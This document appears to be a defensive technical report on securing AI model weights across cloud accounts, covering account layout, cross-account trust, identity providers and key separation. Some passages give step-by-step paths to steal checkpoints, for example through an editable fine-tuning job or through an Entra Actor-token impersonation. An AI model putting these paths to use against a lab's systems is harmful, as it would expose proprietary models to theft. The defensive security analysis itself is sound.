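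| Security tooling | Security team | 10 security engineers | Scanners, alarms, dashboards | Log archive, to read logs; all other working accounts, to view settings and metadata |

The cloud provider's logging service delivers the logs, so the table does not count this delivery as a call. Each AI agent has its own role in the account where it works and cannot take on its researcher's role.

Researchers cannot read the weights account. When they need a checkpoint, a member of the weights team approves the request and the provider's copying service delivers a copy to the research account. An attacker who takes over the research account can therefore steal the copies already there but cannot fetch others without approval. The attacker might submit a request in a researcher's name, so the approver has to check that the researcher really made each request.

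The training account can add checkpoints to the weights account but cannot read, replace or delete those already there. An intruder in the training account could steal the model in training and any earlier checkpoints still on the cluster, but not the lab's other finished models.

No programs run in the weights account, and a service control policy forbids anyone there from starting a machine, so an attacker has no program there to hijack. This arrangement works only because the provider's own service handles the copying.

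The research account is the weakest part of the layout because it has the most users and holds copies of all three model families. File permissions can restrict each researcher to one family, but someone with administrator rights in the account could remove those restrictions and use the keys the account can access.

The software builds account has no permission to enter the other accounts, but four of them install its packages, so an intruder who altered a package could get malicious code running in all four. Each account has its own credential for the package store, which avoids the shared credential in OpenAI's July incident but does not make the packages safe. AWS suggests a separate build account for each application, and a more cautious lab could at least separate the builds for inference from those for research.

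### The same lab on each cloud

The next table, also an illustration, shows where the nine accounts could go in each provider's standard layout. "New" marks a group that the lab adds. The Google Cloud names follow the blueprint's general pattern without its random endings.

| Account | AWS organizational unit | Google Cloud folder and project | Azure management group and subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
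| Weights | Weights (new) | weights (new): prj-w-weights | Weights (new): weights |
| Keys | Keys (new) | keys (new): prj-k-kms | Keys (new): keys |
| Training | Workloads | production: prj-p-training | Corp: training |
| Research | Research (new) | research (new): prj-r-research | Research (new): research |
| Evaluation | Workloads | production: prj-p-evaluation | Corp: evaluation |
| Inference | Workloads | production: prj-p-inference | Online: inference |
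| Software builds | Deployments | common: prj-c-builds | Corp: builds |
| Log archive | Security | common: prj-c-logging | Platform: management |
| Security tooling | Security | common: prj-c-scc | Platform: security |

Research has its own group on every cloud because the usual places for experiments, such as a sandbox or development folder, often have looser rules. The lab also keeps encryption keys outside the standard groups. On AWS, Control Tower restricts creating more accounts under the Security OU. Google's blueprint puts each environment's keys project in the same folder as its workloads, so an administrator of the whole folder could control both the encrypted files and the keys. Separate folders let the lab give those powers to different people.

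The log archive and security tooling projects share a folder on Google Cloud, as they do in the blueprint. An administrator of the common folder would have the same rights in both projects and in the software builds project. The AWS version does not have this weakness, because an OU cannot pass permissions down to its accounts. A lab that adopts the Google version should keep the number of folder administrators very small or move the logs to their own folder.

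The builds project on Google Cloud should also stay separate from the blueprint's deployment pipeline, which sits in the bootstrap folder. Researchers submit code to the builds project every day, while the bootstrap pipeline can change the lab's networks, projects and permissions. If both used the same project, a flaw in the system that handles researchers' code might give an intruder control of the pipeline. A similar risk exists on AWS with StackSets, a tool for setting up resources in many accounts at once. AWS notes that delegating StackSets to an account gives it full administrative access to deploy resources in the organization's other accounts. The example lab should therefore not delegate StackSets to its builds account.

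## How access passes from one account to another

In the example lab, an evaluation program can decrypt a model only because the keys account lets it use a key there. This permission is a trust relationship between the two accounts. AWS calls the account with the resource the "trusting" account and the account with the identity the "trusted" account. An intruder who takes over the trusted identity gets the same access, and so does anyone who can make that identity run a program they choose. Administrators can usually list an account's trust relationships but may struggle to list everyone who can use them.

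### Roles and bucket policies on AWS

An AWS account usually lets outsiders in through a role. The role has a permissions policy, which lists what it may do, and a trust policy, which lists who may assume it. Suppose the weights account had a role called "checkpoint reader" for a program in the evaluation account:

1. The program asks AWS for the role.
2. AWS checks that the program's own policy lets it assume the role and that the role's trust policy accepts the program.
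3. AWS sends back a temporary credential.
4. The program reads the checkpoint with that credential. Requests made with it have the role's permissions instead of the program's own.

A trust policy can name a whole account or, as AWS explains, just one role in it. If the weights account trusts the whole evaluation account, the evaluation account's administrators decide who gets in. In AWS's *IAM tutorial*, developers should be able to use a role in another account but analysts should not. The analysts already have broad permissions, so the administrator has to explicitly deny them use of the role. AWS also notes that a user who is allowed to assume any role can assume every role, in any account, that trusts the user's whole account. A role that reads weights should therefore trust only specific roles.

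The weights account could instead name the evaluation program in its bucket policy. AWS explains that the program then keeps its own permissions while it reads. It can therefore copy a checkpoint directly into a bucket in its own account. A program that has assumed a role may have to download the file and upload it again under its own identity, which would slow a thief only a little.

Bucket policies can also grant access to whole accounts. AWS's *Examples of policies for delegating access* describes an account that gives a second account full access to a bucket. The second account then passes that access on to its own users. The policy lists only the second account's number, so the bucket's owner can't tell from it how many people can read the files.

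A program can also chain roles by using one role's credential to assume another. For example, a researcher might assume a role in the evaluation account and use that role's credential to assume the "checkpoint reader" role in the weights account. The trust policy in the weights account lists only the evaluation role, so the weights team would have to inspect the evaluation account to learn that the researcher has access.

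According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a chained session lasts at most one hour, while administrators can let other sessions run for up to 12 hours. An hour can still be enough to copy a full model, and a thief can start another chained session for as long as the earlier credential works.

### Borrowed identities

On Google Cloud, a service account is both an identity and a resource that other identities can have permission to use. Someone with permission to impersonate it can get a short-lived credential for it. Someone with permission to attach it to a machine, and to start or control that machine, can run programs as the service account. Either way, they gain access to every file that the service account can read, even if they have no permission of their own to read those files.

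Permission to impersonate a service account in one project can also give access to another project. If the weights project lets a service account from the evaluation project read a bucket, anyone who can impersonate that account can read the bucket too. If an administrator grants the impersonation permission on the whole evaluation project rather than on one service account, the recipient can impersonate every service account in that project.

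AWS has a similar permission, which lets a user pass a role to a machine. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives the example of a user who can pass roles and start machines, and who gains more access than intended by launching a machine with a more powerful role than their own. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, points out that one of AWS's ready-made policies, for people who buy software on its marketplace, allows the same thing. Someone with that policy could start a machine under a privileged role and gain full administrator access to the account.

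Programs on Azure commonly use either a managed identity or an app registration. A managed identity belongs to a machine or service, and Azure handles its credentials. An app registration is an entry for a program in the company's Entra directory, and it can have a secret key that works from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it. Tafani-Dereeper recommends managed identities where possible because they leave no long-lived key to steal.

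Managed identities and programs that sign in through app registrations both get their access through role assignments. A managed identity from the research subscription can read checkpoints in the weights subscription if it is assigned a role that allows this, either on the weights subscription or on a management group above it. Anyone who can run code on a machine can use its managed identity, and anyone who can add a key to an app registration can sign in as that program. The lab therefore has to control who manages these identities as well as what they can read.

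### Build systems that sign in from outside

Many companies build their software on an outside service such as GitHub Actions, which runs jobs whenever developers change their code. These jobs often need access to the company's cloud accounts to install the finished software. Companies used to give the build service a permanent cloud key. Workload identity federation replaces the key with a signed statement that identifies the running job. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) traces the term to Google Cloud in 2021, and other providers have since adopted the practice.

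With GitHub Actions it works as follows:

1. The job asks GitHub for a signed token. The token's "subject" gives the repository (a project's store of code) and details such as the branch, meaning the version of the code.
2. The job sends the token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider verifies GitHub's signature and compares the subject with the conditions that the customer has set.
4. If they match, the provider issues a temporary credential.

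GitHub signs tokens for all its customers, so the signature proves only that the job ran on GitHub. The condition on the token's subject has to keep other customers out. *No keys attached* (2023) reports a test for roles that lack this condition. Researchers at Datadog, a cloud monitoring company, collected the names of more than 500 AWS roles from public code and tried to assume them from an unrelated repository. They succeeded with "a number" of them but did not publish how many.

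One of these roles belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service and gave access to copies of private code. Its configuration file included a check on the subject, but the file had two settings with the same name, and the configuration tool kept only the second, which lacked the check. A reader could easily have missed this. Since June 2025, AWS has blocked the creation of roles with this flaw, but Datadog notes that existing ones remain vulnerable.

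A correct condition can also become unsafe over time. GitHub lets people reuse the names of deleted or renamed accounts, so a stranger could register an abandoned name, recreate the repository and obtain tokens with the old subject. In *Sub:jugation*, Skverer (2026) looked for this problem in thousands of cloud environments that Astrix, a security company, monitors. Anyone could have registered 14% of the GitHub account names trusted by customers' cloud identities on AWS, and 24% of those on Azure. An attacker would also need the name of the cloud identity, and Skverer found such names in plain text in about 13% of roughly 10,000 public build files.

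GitHub (2026) now includes permanent numbers for the owner and the repository in the token subject for every repository created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026. A stranger who recreates a deleted repository after that date therefore gets a subject that should not match the old condition. Other existing repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in, so someone who claimed an abandoned name before July 15 may still be able to get in. A lab should still search its accounts for trust in repositories it no longer owns.

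Even with a permanent identifier, the lab is still exposed to people who can change the trusted repository. BoostSecurity, a software security company, warns that if a role accepts all of an organization's repositories, any member who can write to one of them can run a job that assumes the role. It recommends restricting powerful roles to protected branches, where a developer usually cannot make changes alone. Since February 2026, customers have also been able to base AWS trust policies on other details in tokens from GitHub and three other providers, according to AWS (2026).

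### The confused deputy

A trusted program can give away access without anyone taking it over. In the confused-deputy problem, someone without permission gets a more privileged program to act for them. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains it with a company that monitors cloud costs for many customers. If the example lab hired such a company, the problem could arise like this:

1. The lab creates a role that trusts the company's AWS account, and gives the company the role's name.
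2. A stranger signs up with the same company and gives the name of the lab's role as their own. Role names are not secret, and some are easy to guess.
3. The company's program assumes the role and shows the stranger the lab's data.

The company's request is valid, so AWS cannot detect that the company is acting for the wrong customer. An external ID supplies this information. The company assigns each customer a unique value and includes it in every request made for that customer. If the lab's value is 12345, its trust policy accepts only requests that include 12345. When the stranger asks for the lab's data, the company sends the stranger's value, 67890, and AWS rejects the request. The company has to choose the values itself, because a stranger who could choose one could pick the lab's.

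External IDs do not help if an intruder controls the vendor's systems, because the intruder can send the right value for every customer. The permissions in the role then determine how much the lab loses. Datadog (2024) found that 2% of roles for outside vendors failed to require an external ID, but 10% of vendor integrations let the vendor read all the data in an account or take over the account. These figures are two years old, but they suggest that excessive permissions were the more common problem.

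The cloud provider's own services can also be confused deputies. CloudTrail, for example, can write records from many accounts to one bucket. If the example lab's log archive accepted everything from CloudTrail, a stranger who knew the bucket's name could make CloudTrail put false records there. Letting a provider's service read a bucket of weights without conditions could be much more dangerous, because a stranger might be able to use that service to obtain a checkpoint.

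Source conditions address this. When an AWS service makes such a request, it includes the resource, account and organization it is acting for, and the bucket's policy can require particular values for these. A lab can also apply the rule to all its buckets at once with a resource control policy, although AWS's sample policy exempts requests that do not include a source account, to avoid breaking services that omit it.

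A condition that requires requests to come from the lab's own organization blocks outside accounts, but it does not stop an intruder in the research account, which belongs to the same organization. For weights, the condition should require a specific account or resource.

A lab can create its own confused deputy. Suppose the example lab replaced the person who approves checkpoint requests with a program that could copy any model. A researcher who works only on model A could ask the program for model B, and the cloud would allow the copy because the program has permission. The program would have to check which models the researcher may receive, because external IDs and source conditions don't check this.

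### An indirect path to the weights

As described so far, the example lab does not let researchers run jobs in the training account, and the training account cannot read finished checkpoints. Suppose the lab relaxes these rules to make fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, more convenient:

- Researchers may edit the script of a shared fine-tuning job in the training account without review.
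- The job runs under a role called "tuning job". The weights account lets this role read finished checkpoints of all three model families, and the keys account lets it decrypt them.
- The job saves its results in a bucket in the training account, and researchers may read that bucket.

Each change has a sensible purpose. Together, they let any researcher, or anyone with a researcher's stolen login, take a finished model:

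1. The researcher edits the script so that it also saves a copy of model C with the results.
2. The scheduler starts the job under the "tuning job" role.
3. The job reads and decrypts model C, as the role's permissions allow.
4. The researcher downloads the copy from the results bucket.

The researcher never had permission to read the weights account. An auditor checking the bucket there would find that no researcher could open it. The access log would show a read by "tuning job", which reads checkpoints regularly.

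A more useful check would start with the researcher and follow every identity whose programs they can control. Let D(x) be the files that identity x can open directly, and C(x) the set of identities whose programs x can control. The files that x can reach, R(x), are then

R(x) = D(x) ∪ R(y₁) ∪ R(y₂) ∪ …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the identities in C(x). The researcher's D contains the research copies and the job's results. The D of "tuning job" contains the finished checkpoints of all three families. Since the researcher controls the job's script, their R contains those checkpoints too. With hundreds of roles, following these links by hand becomes impractical, and a lab needs software to search for them.

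To break the path, the lab should remove the "tuning job" role's permission to read the weights account. Researchers can fine-tune on the research account's smaller cluster, using copies that the weights team has approved. The lab should also check whether "tuning job" can read the unfinished checkpoints in the training account, because the edited script could copy those as well.

Other fixes are less reliable. The lab could require someone to review each change to the script, but the reviewer might miss a few harmful lines in a long experiment. The lab could also stop researchers from reading the results bucket, but a script with internet access could send the model elsewhere. On Google Cloud the same path could run through a service account attached to the job's machine, and on Azure through a managed identity.

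### How common over-broad trust is

The public measurements cover cloud customers in general rather than AI laboratories. The one that addresses trust between accounts most directly is *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), by the security company Tenable. It reports that 53% of organizations let outside accounts assume highly risky, excessive permissions. In 14% of organizations, trusted outsiders could reach more than three quarters of all cloud resources.

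The same analysis found that 18% of organizations had roles with excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could assume. Of the roles made for SageMaker, an AWS service for building and training models, 73% were inactive. An attacker may still be able to use an inactive role if its trust policy remains. Tenable (2026) collected most of the data between April and October 2025 but did not state in its announcement how many organizations it studied. It also sells products that find these problems, so the percentages are best treated as rough indications.

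In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications containing 1,293 short programs for AWS Lambda. Their software analyzed each program's code to determine which permissions it needed, then compared those with the permissions its policy granted. Nearly half of the applications (47.7%) had more permissions than they needed. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two, although applications with wildcards, which grant whole groups of permissions at once, probably account for most of the average of 419.

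The study also found that 18.8% of applications had unnecessary permissions that can help an intruder gain further access, such as permission to assume or pass roles. The overprivilege ratio was 95.94 when all the programs in an application shared one policy, compared with 3.60 when each program had its own. This supports giving each training or evaluation job a separate role. However, Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined published code rather than live accounts, and did not measure how many of the permissions led to another account.

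Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) covers live accounts at thousands of organizations, all of them Datadog customers, and publishes the searches behind its figures. Among organizations that use GitHub Actions, it found large differences in how build jobs sign in to each cloud:

| Cloud | Only federation | Both federation and long-lived keys | Only long-lived keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
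| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

Organizations in the middle column have adopted the safer method but still have keys that a thief could steal.

Datadog also found that the share of organizations with a data perimeter on AWS, which restricts access to expected accounts or networks, rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. This count is generous, since a single bucket policy with a suitable condition qualifies. Only 0.4% used resource control policies to create a perimeter, so very few had one that would automatically cover a new bucket of checkpoints. Over the same period, the share running machines in the management account, which AWS advises against, rose from 9% to 14%.

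## When every account trusts the same login system

The example lab limits who may enter each account, but the accounts do not check people's identities themselves. Most companies leave that to an identity provider, a system that signs people in and confirms their identity to every connected account. Okta, Microsoft Entra, Google Workspace and AWS's IAM Identity Center can all do this. With a single provider, staff can use one login for everything, and the company can cut off a departing employee everywhere at once. But an attacker who takes over the provider may be able to enter every account.

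### From login to temporary role

Suppose the example lab runs on AWS and its staff sign in with Okta. A researcher enters the research account as follows:

1. She opens AWS's access portal, which sends her browser to Okta.
2. Okta checks her password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key (a small device that she plugs in and touches). It may also check that she is using a company laptop.
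3. Okta sends her browser back to AWS with a signed statement of who she is.
4. IAM Identity Center verifies the signature and shows her the accounts and permissions that the lab has assigned to her.
5. She picks one, and AWS issues a temporary credential for the matching role in the research account.

Identity Center creates these roles when an administrator assigns a set of permissions, adding a corresponding role to each account and updating it whenever the set changes, according to AWS's *IAM roles created by IAM Identity Center*. A lab can also bypass Identity Center by creating a role by hand that accepts an identity provider's signed statements directly. AWS provides a sample trust policy for such a role.

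Azure and Google Cloud need no matching role in each account, because they grant permissions directly to the person's identity.

After a user logs in, the provider stores a session cookie in the browser. This short piece of data proves that the user has already signed in, so someone who copies it can often continue the session without the password or the hardware key.

### Where an attacker can enter

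| What the attacker gets | How the attacker uses it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| A help-desk reset | Phones the help desk posing as an employee, has the employee's hardware key replaced, and signs in | The accounts that employee may enter |
| A session cookie | Continues an employee's session | The same accounts, unless the provider asks for fresh proof |
| Administrator rights at the provider | Creates users, adds them to groups and resets logins | Potentially every account that accepts the provider |
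| The provider's signing key | Forges statements in any employee's name, with no login for the provider to record | Every account that accepts statements signed with that key |

A reset or a stolen cookie can be as serious as the last two if the employee administers the provider.

According to AWS's *Using service-linked roles for IAM Identity Center*, Identity Center can create and delete its own roles in a customer's accounts and attach policies to them. An attacker who administered it could therefore create a powerful role in the weights account, even if the lab had never given anyone access to that account through Identity Center.

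### Why thirty accounts may be one barrier

The argument against relying on a single provider has three premises:

1. Two accounts are independent barriers against an attacker only if no single failure opens both.
2. An attacker who controls an identity provider can enter any account that accepts it, by signing in as someone with access.
3. All of the lab's accounts accept the same provider.

If all three are true, thirty accounts amount to one barrier against an attacker who controls the provider. Suppose a theft requires access to n accounts. Let p be the yearly chance that an attacker takes over the provider, and q the chance of breaking into any one account by other means. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker gets into all n accounts is

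P = p + (1 − p) × qⁿ

With invented values of 1% for p and 5% for q, the chance is about 6% for one account, 1.25% for two and 1% for thirty. Adding accounts soon stops helping because the chance cannot fall below p.

The conclusion applies only to attackers who control the provider. A thief with one researcher's login can still reach only what that researcher can, so separate accounts are still useful. Premise 2 is also less certain than it looks, because an intruder may have only partial control of a provider.

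### Okta's support system, 2023

The Okta breach of October 2023 is an example of partial control. The intruder used a service account's password to enter Okta's customer support system. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, noted in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023) that this system is separate from the login service. The password had been saved in an employee's personal Google profile, which the employee had signed in to on a work laptop. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), Bradbury considers a compromise of the employee's Google account or personal device the most likely source of the leak.

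Between September 28 and October 17, the intruder had access to files from 134 customers. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic, which customers make to help support staff diagnose faults. These recordings contained session cookies, which the intruder used to hijack sessions at five customers.

One of the five was the security company BeyondTrust. BeyondTrust (2023) reports that the intruder tried to use an administrator's session within 30 minutes of the administrator uploading a recording. The administrator's hardware-backed login did not help, because the cookie came from a session that had already passed that check. A rule requiring a company-managed device blocked the intruder from the administrators' web console. But the rule did not cover Okta's API, the interface through which programs send commands, and the intruder used the API to create a new user account. BeyondTrust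 disabled the user account before anyone could sign in.

At the password manager company 1Password, the intruder edited and activated a link between Okta and another identity provider, according to the company's report quoted in Security Affairs' *How did the Okta Support breach impact 1Password?*. A link like this can let an outside provider authenticate a company's own staff. TechTarget reporter Waldman writes that the attempt failed.

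An intruder with a stolen Okta administrator session could have opened every account in the example lab. The intruder could have created two users and added both to the weights team's group, defeating the rule that two members must enter together. The same method would have worked for the keys account, and for the management account if its two administrators also signed in through Okta. The attack might still have failed at the last step if AWS logins required a company laptop and the intruder could not change that rule.

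The lab would have had to notice the attack itself. 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29 and BeyondTrust on October 2, but Okta did not disable the stolen service account until October 17. Its investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because the intruder had opened files through a tab that produced a different kind of log entry.

Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) say in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the internet company Cloudflare found the intruder more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. They credit Cloudflare's own access and network controls with keeping the intruder out of the production network, which suggests that such controls can still work after the login system is compromised. However, attackers returned in November and used credentials taken in the Okta breach to enter a Cloudflare server, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare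 hacked* (2024).

### The Entra flaw, 2025

A flaw in Microsoft Entra came much closer to the total failure described in the argument. *One Token to rule them all* (2025) is an account of the flaw by the security researcher who discovered it.

Microsoft's services used undocumented credentials called Actor tokens to act for users when communicating with each other. Anyone with such a token could attach an unsigned note naming the user to impersonate. An old interface to Entra failed to check that the token and the user came from the same tenant, a flaw known as CVE-2025-55241. The researcher could therefore use one token from a test tenant to act as any user in any other tenant, including a Global Administrator.

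If the example lab had used Azure, an attacker could have proceeded as follows:

1. Look up the lab's tenant number, which is public.
2. Find the internal number of any user. These numbers are sequential, so guessing one would take minutes to hours.
3. Impersonate that user to list the Global Administrators.
4. Impersonate a Global Administrator and create a new administrator account.
5. Sign in with the new account and take control of all nine subscriptions, through the setting that lets Global Administrators give themselves access.

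The lab would have had no record of the first three steps. Creating the account would usually have left a log entry, but under a real administrator's name. Using Entra to sign in to AWS would not have protected the lab either, because the new account could also have signed in to outside services that trust the directory.

The researcher reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide by July 17. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its own records. Customers could search their logs for suspicious changes, but the old interface did not log reads, so they could not check whether anyone had copied their directory.

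### Comparable cases in 2026

Microsoft has since disclosed several more critical flaws in Entra. The closest in severity is CVE-2026-69836, which could have let an outsider run code on the service without logging in. Microsoft (2026) rated its severity 10 out of 10 and said it had already fixed it. The August 20 notice listed the flaw as exploited, but Microsoft corrected this to "not exploited" the next day without immediately explaining why, according to *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID* (Jones, 2026). The notice does not describe what an attacker could have reached, so it is unclear whether this flaw would also have given access to every tenant. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42901* (2026) lists another Entra flaw, from May, that had the same score and was also not exploited.

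In November, attackers exploited a flaw in Entra Connect Health, a related monitoring service, to read information about tenants and the email addresses of administrators (Reyes, 2026, *Entra Connect Health flaw exploited to read tenant metadata*). This data would not have given them access to any of the example lab's accounts, but it would have shown a phisher whom to target.

Criminals also continue to target employees directly. ThreatRoundup's *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake 'Legal' Okta Logins* (2026) describes callers who send staff to copies of their company's login page. The group behind the calls has named seven US companies as victims, but none has confirmed a breach.

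### Can a lab add a second barrier?

A separate directory for the weights, keys and management accounts would protect against many of these attacks. Administrators of the main directory would have no rights in it, so a stolen administrator session or a help-desk reset in the main directory would not give an attacker access to the weights account. In the Okta case, the intruder would also have needed a support file from the second directory. But a second Entra directory would not have helped against the 2025 flaw, because one token worked across tenants. The researcher thought an attacker in the public cloud probably could not reach Microsoft's national clouds, which use their own signing keys, but was unable to test this. A lab that wants protection from a flaw in its provider's system therefore needs a second directory from a different provider, or at least one that uses separate signing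 keys and software.

On AWS, the lab could create a role in the weights account that accepts logins only from the second provider. It would also have to block access through Identity Center. AWS gives the roles that Identity Center creates a fixed name prefix, so a service control policy could deny roles with that prefix every action in the weights account. Administrators of the management account can remove this policy, so they should log in through the second provider too.

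Hardware-bound sign-in is effective against fake login pages. KBY Technologies' *Okta* (2026) explains that passkeys, login keys tied to the genuine website, defeat the page-copying kit used by the Inception callers. Passkeys also make resets harder to abuse. Cloudflare points out that an attacker who changed an employee's password at Okta would also have to replace the employee's hardware key, although a careless help desk could still replace it for them. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as a pretext to trick employees and then set up lasting multi-factor access of their own.

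Hardware keys do little against a session stolen after login, as happened at BeyondTrust. Okta now makes its customers' administrators sign in again if it detects a change of network. This would probably have stopped the BeyondTrust intruder, who connected from Malaysia.

Device checks helped BeyondTrust, but only where Okta applied them. They would not have blocked the Actor tokens, which were exempt from Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules about devices and sign-in methods. So a login provider's own checks cannot be relied on when the provider itself fails.

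Requiring approval inside the weights account could provide a separate barrier if approvers prove their identity without the shared login provider. For example, each member of the weights team could register a hardware key directly with an approval system in that account. An attacker who controlled Okta could then impersonate two team members but could not approve the request. This works only if the attacker cannot also use Okta to get a role that can switch off the approval system.

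Many companies also try to give employees no standing access, meaning that they have no permanent permissions and request them when needed, perhaps for an hour. This helps against a stolen login because the thief has to make a request that someone may question. It helps less against an attacker who can impersonate the approver. The tool that grants access can also become a shared point of failure. BeyondTrust's *AWS Identity Center*, a setup guide for such a tool, tells customers to let the tool assume a role in every account it manages. A lab could go further and allow changes to the weights account only through reviewed code, but if the code site uses the same login system, an attacker who can impersonate employees could submit a change as one and approve it as another.

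### The cost of a second provider

In the example lab, the second directory would need accounts for at most 12 people: six from the weights team, four from the key team and the two administrators of the management account. They would have to carry another hardware key and sign in twice on some days, which seems a small inconvenience for separating the finished checkpoints from the main login system.

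Removing people who leave would be slower with a second directory. Many companies connect their main login system to the personnel system, so that a dismissal closes the person's login automatically. If someone has to update the second directory by hand, a dismissed engineer might keep access to the weights for days. With 12 people, the lab could compare the directory with its staff list every day, but with 200 it would probably need to automate the removals. The automation should only be able to disable users, because it could become a shared weakness if it could also create them.

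The lab would also have more emergency logins to guard. Each login provider can fail or lock out its administrators, so the accounts that trust it need an emergency login that works without it. For encryption keys whose policies name Identity Center roles, AWS recommends also naming at least one role created outside Identity Center. An emergency login bypasses the provider's checks by design, so the lab should keep its credentials offline, split them between two people and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses them.

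A second provider can easily share weaknesses with the first. If the same help desk resets both logins, an attacker may be able to open both with one phone call. An attacker who controls the first provider may also get into the second if its password-reset messages go to email accounts that the first controls. If staff use one laptop for both, taking over that laptop may be enough. The weights and key teams should have separate laptops for this work, and two colleagues should identify the person face to face before a login is reset.

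None of this protects the working copies in the research account, because its 200 users would still sign in through the main provider.

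## Keeping encryption keys apart from the weights

The example lab keeps its encryption keys and its finished checkpoints in different accounts, run by different people. An intruder who takes over the weights account should therefore get only encrypted files. How well this works depends on whose permission the cloud checks before it decrypts a file, which differs among the three providers.

### Envelope encryption

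A key service holds encryption keys and uses them on request without releasing them. It usually keeps them in hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices. Passing a 2 TB checkpoint through an HSM would be slow, so cloud providers use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the checkpoint and a master key in the key service encrypts the data key.

AWS's *External key stores* describes how a storage service typically saves a file:

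1. The storage service asks the key service for a data key.
2. The key service generates a 256-bit key and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted with the master key.
3. The storage service encrypts the file with the readable copy, destroys that copy and stores the encrypted one with the file.

To read the file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key back to the key service, which decrypts it with the master key. A data key is only 32 bytes, so the key service does no more work for a huge file than for a small one. Microsoft likewise recommends keeping only the master key in the HSM when encrypting large amounts of data on Azure.

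On AWS, reading an encrypted checkpoint requires permission to read the file and permission to use the master key.

### Why the master key belongs in another account

If the lab kept its master keys in the weights account, an administrator there could edit both the bucket's policy and the key's policy, and so let anyone read the weights. With the keys in a separate account, the administrator can still let anyone download the encrypted files, but only the key team can let them decrypt the files. The key team can give itself permission to use a key but cannot download the encrypted files. A thief therefore has to compromise both teams, or someone who can already download and decrypt the files.

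The example lab needs at most 15 master keys, one for each of its three model families in each of up to five accounts. An evaluation program that is allowed to decrypt model A in its own account cannot use that permission to decrypt model B, or copies of model A in other accounts.

The arrangement also lets four people make every checkpoint unreadable by destroying the keys. Google Cloud reduces the risk of accidents by first scheduling a key for destruction, which gives the customer some time to restore it.

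### Key policies and grants on AWS

AWS's *Encryption of custom models* shows how the permissions work in Bedrock, where customers can fine-tune models that AWS then stores. By default, Bedrock encrypts these models with keys that AWS owns, and customers cannot manage those keys or audit their use. Customers who want control must choose their own key.

Every such key has one key policy, which lists who may use the key and how. In AWS's sample policy, the role that creates a model can generate data keys, decrypt them and create grants. A role that only runs the finished model can only decrypt. AWS also recommends a condition that accepts only requests made through Bedrock, so someone who steals the credentials for one of these roles cannot call the key service directly to decrypt a data key.

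A grant is a separate permission to use a key for particular operations. The customer can withdraw it without editing the key policy. Bedrock uses two kinds:

- A primary grant lets Bedrock use the key for as long as the custom model exists. Bedrock gives it up when the customer deletes the model.
- A secondary grant covers one task, such as copying the model, and ends when the task does.

Customers can cut off Bedrock's access at any time by revoking the grant or changing the key policy.

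A lab that trains its own models could use short-lived grants in the same way, such as to let a repair program decrypt one model for an afternoon. But grants make access harder to audit because they don't appear in the key policy. Anyone who can create grants can also pass access on to others. In the example lab, only the key team should be able to create grants freely, and the security team should monitor CloudTrail, which records each new one.

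### The same idea on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Azure also let customers manage their own master keys, but their storage services normally check permissions differently. When someone reads an encrypted file on Google Cloud, Cloud Storage calls the key service under its own service identity, so the reader needs permission only for the file. Azure Storage similarly uses an identity that the customer assigned to the storage account.

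Cloud Storage uses its own access to the key to decrypt checkpoints for anyone with permission to read the bucket, which removes much of the benefit of a separate keys account. An administrator of the weights project could give a stranger that permission, and the stranger could then read the decrypted checkpoints. The key team could stop this only by cutting off Cloud Storage's access to the key, which would block everyone else too.

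The lab can restore the second check by encrypting checkpoints before uploading them (client-side encryption). Each program then calls the key service under its own identity, and the storage service never handles unencrypted weights. Google Cloud and AWS both support this use of their keys. However, every program that loads weights needs code to decrypt them, and the provider's copying service can no longer re-encrypt a checkpoint while copying it to another account.

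Azure also offers Managed HSM, which gives each customer a dedicated cluster of HSMs. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, Managed HSM's permissions for using keys are independent of Azure's ordinary roles. A Global Administrator who takes control of every subscription therefore doesn't automatically get to use the keys. But Managed HSM relies on Entra to identify people, so an attacker who can impersonate a Managed HSM administrator could probably gain access.

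### Keys held outside the cloud

With an external key store, the master key stays on a system outside the cloud provider, and the provider has to call that system whenever it needs to decrypt a data key. AWS (2022) introduced this option for customers whose rules require them to hold their own keys. When someone saves a file, the request travels as follows:

1. The storage service asks AWS's key service for a data key.
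2. The key service generates one and encrypts it with key material that never leaves AWS.
3. It sends the encrypted data key to a proxy, which is a program that the customer runs.
4. The proxy checks that the request came from AWS. It can also apply the customer's own rules about who may use the key.
5. The customer's key manager encrypts the data key a second time with the external key.
6. AWS's key service returns the readable data key and the doubly encrypted copy to the storage service.

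Reading the file requires both layers of decryption, so neither AWS nor the customer alone can decrypt the data key. If the customer loses the external key, nobody can recover the data.

Google's Cloud External Key Manager uses the same two layers. It works with services including object storage, the Lustre cluster file system and Vertex AI, Google's machine learning platform. Customers can add Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason code to each request for a key. The code might show that the customer's own program is trying to read a file, or that a Google employee is handling a support case. The customer can refuse requests with particular codes. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, the feature is available only with Assured Workloads, a set of control packages for regulated customers, and only some of those packages let an external key manager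 enforce the customer's rules for refusing requests.

Azure Managed HSM can forward requests to customer-owned hardware. Singal (2026) reports in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* that this feature became generally available in October 2026.

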